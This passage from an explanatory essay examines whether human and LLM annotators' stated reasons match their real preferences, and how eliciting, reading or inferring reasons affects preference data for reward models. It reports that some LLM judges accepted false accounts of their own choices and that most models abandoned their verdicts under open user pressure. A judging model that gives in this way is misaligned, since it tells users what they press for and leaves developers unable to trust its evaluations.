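The experiment is also better evidence about reasons than about labels, because participants clicked on their real choice before the switch. The switch then attached a false reason to a genuine vote. Wu argues that unstable preferences threaten reward models, and shows that reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels halves the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, but the switch did not reverse any labels.

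Some LLM judges also accepted a false account of their own choice. Wu told 15 models, most of them now old, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. When the models had first given a verdict without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Having already written a reason seems to have helped it keep to its real choice, but this happened in only four of the models. Open pressure was far more effective than a false reminder. When the user said that the other answer was much better, the typical model changed its verdict in 91 per cent of cases.

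### When people know their own criteria

The best evidence that stated reasons are the real ones comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the ratings.

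The average correlation between the weights people said they gave to attributes and the weights they actually gave was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. People were worse at describing their method of combining the attributes, such as looking only at the most important one. Between 35 and 47 per cent described it correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

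Participants might have inferred their weights by remembering their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers showed all of a participant's choices to another person, who was paid for accuracy. These observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. People apparently knew something about their choices that observers could not see, which contradicts the strongest version of Nisbett and Wilson's theory.

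The two sets of results are compatible if each is read narrowly. Morris and colleagues listed every attribute for participants and told them in advance to notice how they chose. The shoppers had no such list, and nobody regards position as a reason for buying stockings. An annotator can probably report fairly well whether accuracy mattered more than tone, especially from a menu that includes both. A free-text rationale is much less likely to reveal an influence that the annotator would consider irrelevant. The accuracy of participants' self-reports in the Morris study also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no measure of personality or ability reliably predicted who would do well.

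### How giving a reason changes the judgement

Giving a reason for a vote, even an honest one, can change the vote. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine Consumer Reports had ranked. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the students who didn't write reasons.

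In a second experiment, on university courses, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the courses that former students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down whatever is easiest to put into words, such as a jam's lumpiness, and then adjust their opinion to fit.

People can reasonably disagree with experts about jam, so a lower correlation with the experts' ratings does not prove that the participants' ratings were worse. A later experiment by Wilson and other colleagues partly addresses this objection. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice a few weeks later.

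The effect of giving reasons depends on the task. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), John McMackin and Paul Slovic again found that giving reasons made people less accurate at judging how much others would like advertisements, a largely intuitive task. They also found that giving reasons helped on a task that rewarded analysis.

Research on accountability, however, suggests that having to explain a judgment can improve it. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence from a murder trial in different orders and judged whether the defendant was guilty. The evidence they read first had too much influence, except on those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling people after they had read the evidence did not help, presumably because they had already formed an impression and could only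 defend it.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically when they know in advance that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares how they reached their judgement. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to agree with it. Accountability can also make judgement worse by encouraging people to use all the information they have. In another experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

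A required rationale should therefore help most when an annotator has to check evidence, such as whether a program runs or a citation exists, and knows about the requirement before reading. Requiring one is riskier for poems, jokes and tone, where a real preference may be hard to put into words. A forum that asks for a reason only after someone clicks the downvote button will probably lead more voters to justify their vote than to reconsider it. The forum also shows voters the running score, so they know what the audience thinks.

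A developer could ask annotators for a quick choice and then a rationale, let them change the choice afterwards, and keep both versions. Comparing the two would show how often explaining a choice changed it. Someone would still have to judge whether the second choice was better.

### How reading a reason changes the judgement

Written reasons can also influence other voters. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using everyday questions from two multiple-choice datasets, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. People read an argument for an answer, an argument against it, or both, then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers made without arguments.

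One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o generated one argument that a bedroom was a plausible answer because it is private, and another that it was implausible because many people share one. Neither argument added any facts about the person.

| Arguments shown | Social IQA, correct answer | Social IQA, wrong answer | CommonsenseQA, correct answer | CommonsenseQA, wrong answer |
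|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer had the largest effect and lowered the ratings of correct answers by more than a point. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct ones less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean it is only plausible.

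In every case, the gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank. On Social IQA it fell from 1.76 points without arguments to 0.97 with both, so people who saw both arguments still told the answers apart less well than people who saw none. The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, which could explain some of the change. That doesn't affect the comparison between arguments for and against an answer, where ratings differed by about a point whether the answer was correct or wrong.

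These arguments came from a model that had instructions to defend one side whatever the truth. Honest critics may do better, and passing on reasons in a Delphi panel can correct a shared mistake. But influence of this kind has a cost even when the average argument is sound, because people who read the same argument tend to make the same errors. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

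n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With 100 raters and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about nine. A site or developer can avoid much of the loss by collecting each person's vote before showing them anyone else's reasons. A second vote afterwards would show how far the reasons had moved them.

### Inferring criteria from many votes

Researchers can also look for the criterion in the votes themselves, without asking anyone for a reason. The method that Movva and colleagues checked against annotators' explanations does this in four steps:

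1. A language model converts each of the two answers into an embedding, and the program subtracts one from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to describe its input with only a few components, learns 32 recurring kinds of difference.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a given difference is large and names it, for example "uses emojis".
4. A regression estimates how much each difference changes an answer's chance of winning.

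For one difference, the last step uses the formula

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the size of the difference, ℓ is the gap in length between the answers, and σ is the S-shaped function that the Bradley–Terry model also uses. The number of interest is β. Including ℓ keeps the method from crediting emojis, for instance, with a preference for longer answers.

Predictions based on these named differences improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings contain little information about correctness. The method can therefore recover many criteria of style and content, but it is poorly suited to discovering that annotators were checking facts.

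Naming a criterion lets a developer act on it. Arena's users often voted against refusals of harmful requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this most strongly, the safety score of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, with no clear loss on other tests. They also found that most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

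A criterion can predict votes without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmental concerns would be a surprising explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to mark sustainability down everywhere, including for users who ask about it. A note such as "I didn't ask about the environment" would have made the reason for the votes clear.

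*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from reasons that people might give. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one, then condenses these into a short list of criteria. For films, the ten criteria included emotional depth and humour. The model also compares options on each criterion, and the method uses these comparisons to find a direction in the embeddings that corresponds to that criterion. A preference model then learns from a person's choices using only those directions.

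The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. The model predicted a person's other choices more accurately when restricted to the ten criteria than when restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Compared with the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most, the criteria gave better predictions for dilemmas but only about equally good ones for films.

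Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could correct it. In one version they kept or removed each inference, and in the other they changed its strength.

| Correction by participants | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the votes alone fit many explanations. Participants who kept or removed inferences about their taste in films clearly preferred the resulting summary, but it predicted their choices no better. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that an inferred criterion is the real one, because people may accept a plausible account of themselves for the same reason they give one.

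The two methods are likely to produce different errors. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider only criteria that a language model finds sensible, so they would probably miss an influence like the position of the stockings. Movva and colleagues can find influences that nobody would think to mention, but they acknowledge they cannot be sure a feature caused the votes it predicts. To find out, a developer has to change the suspected feature and collect new votes. If answers that mention sustainability lose when people ask for a cheap hotel but win when they ask for a green one, the annotators were judging relevance.
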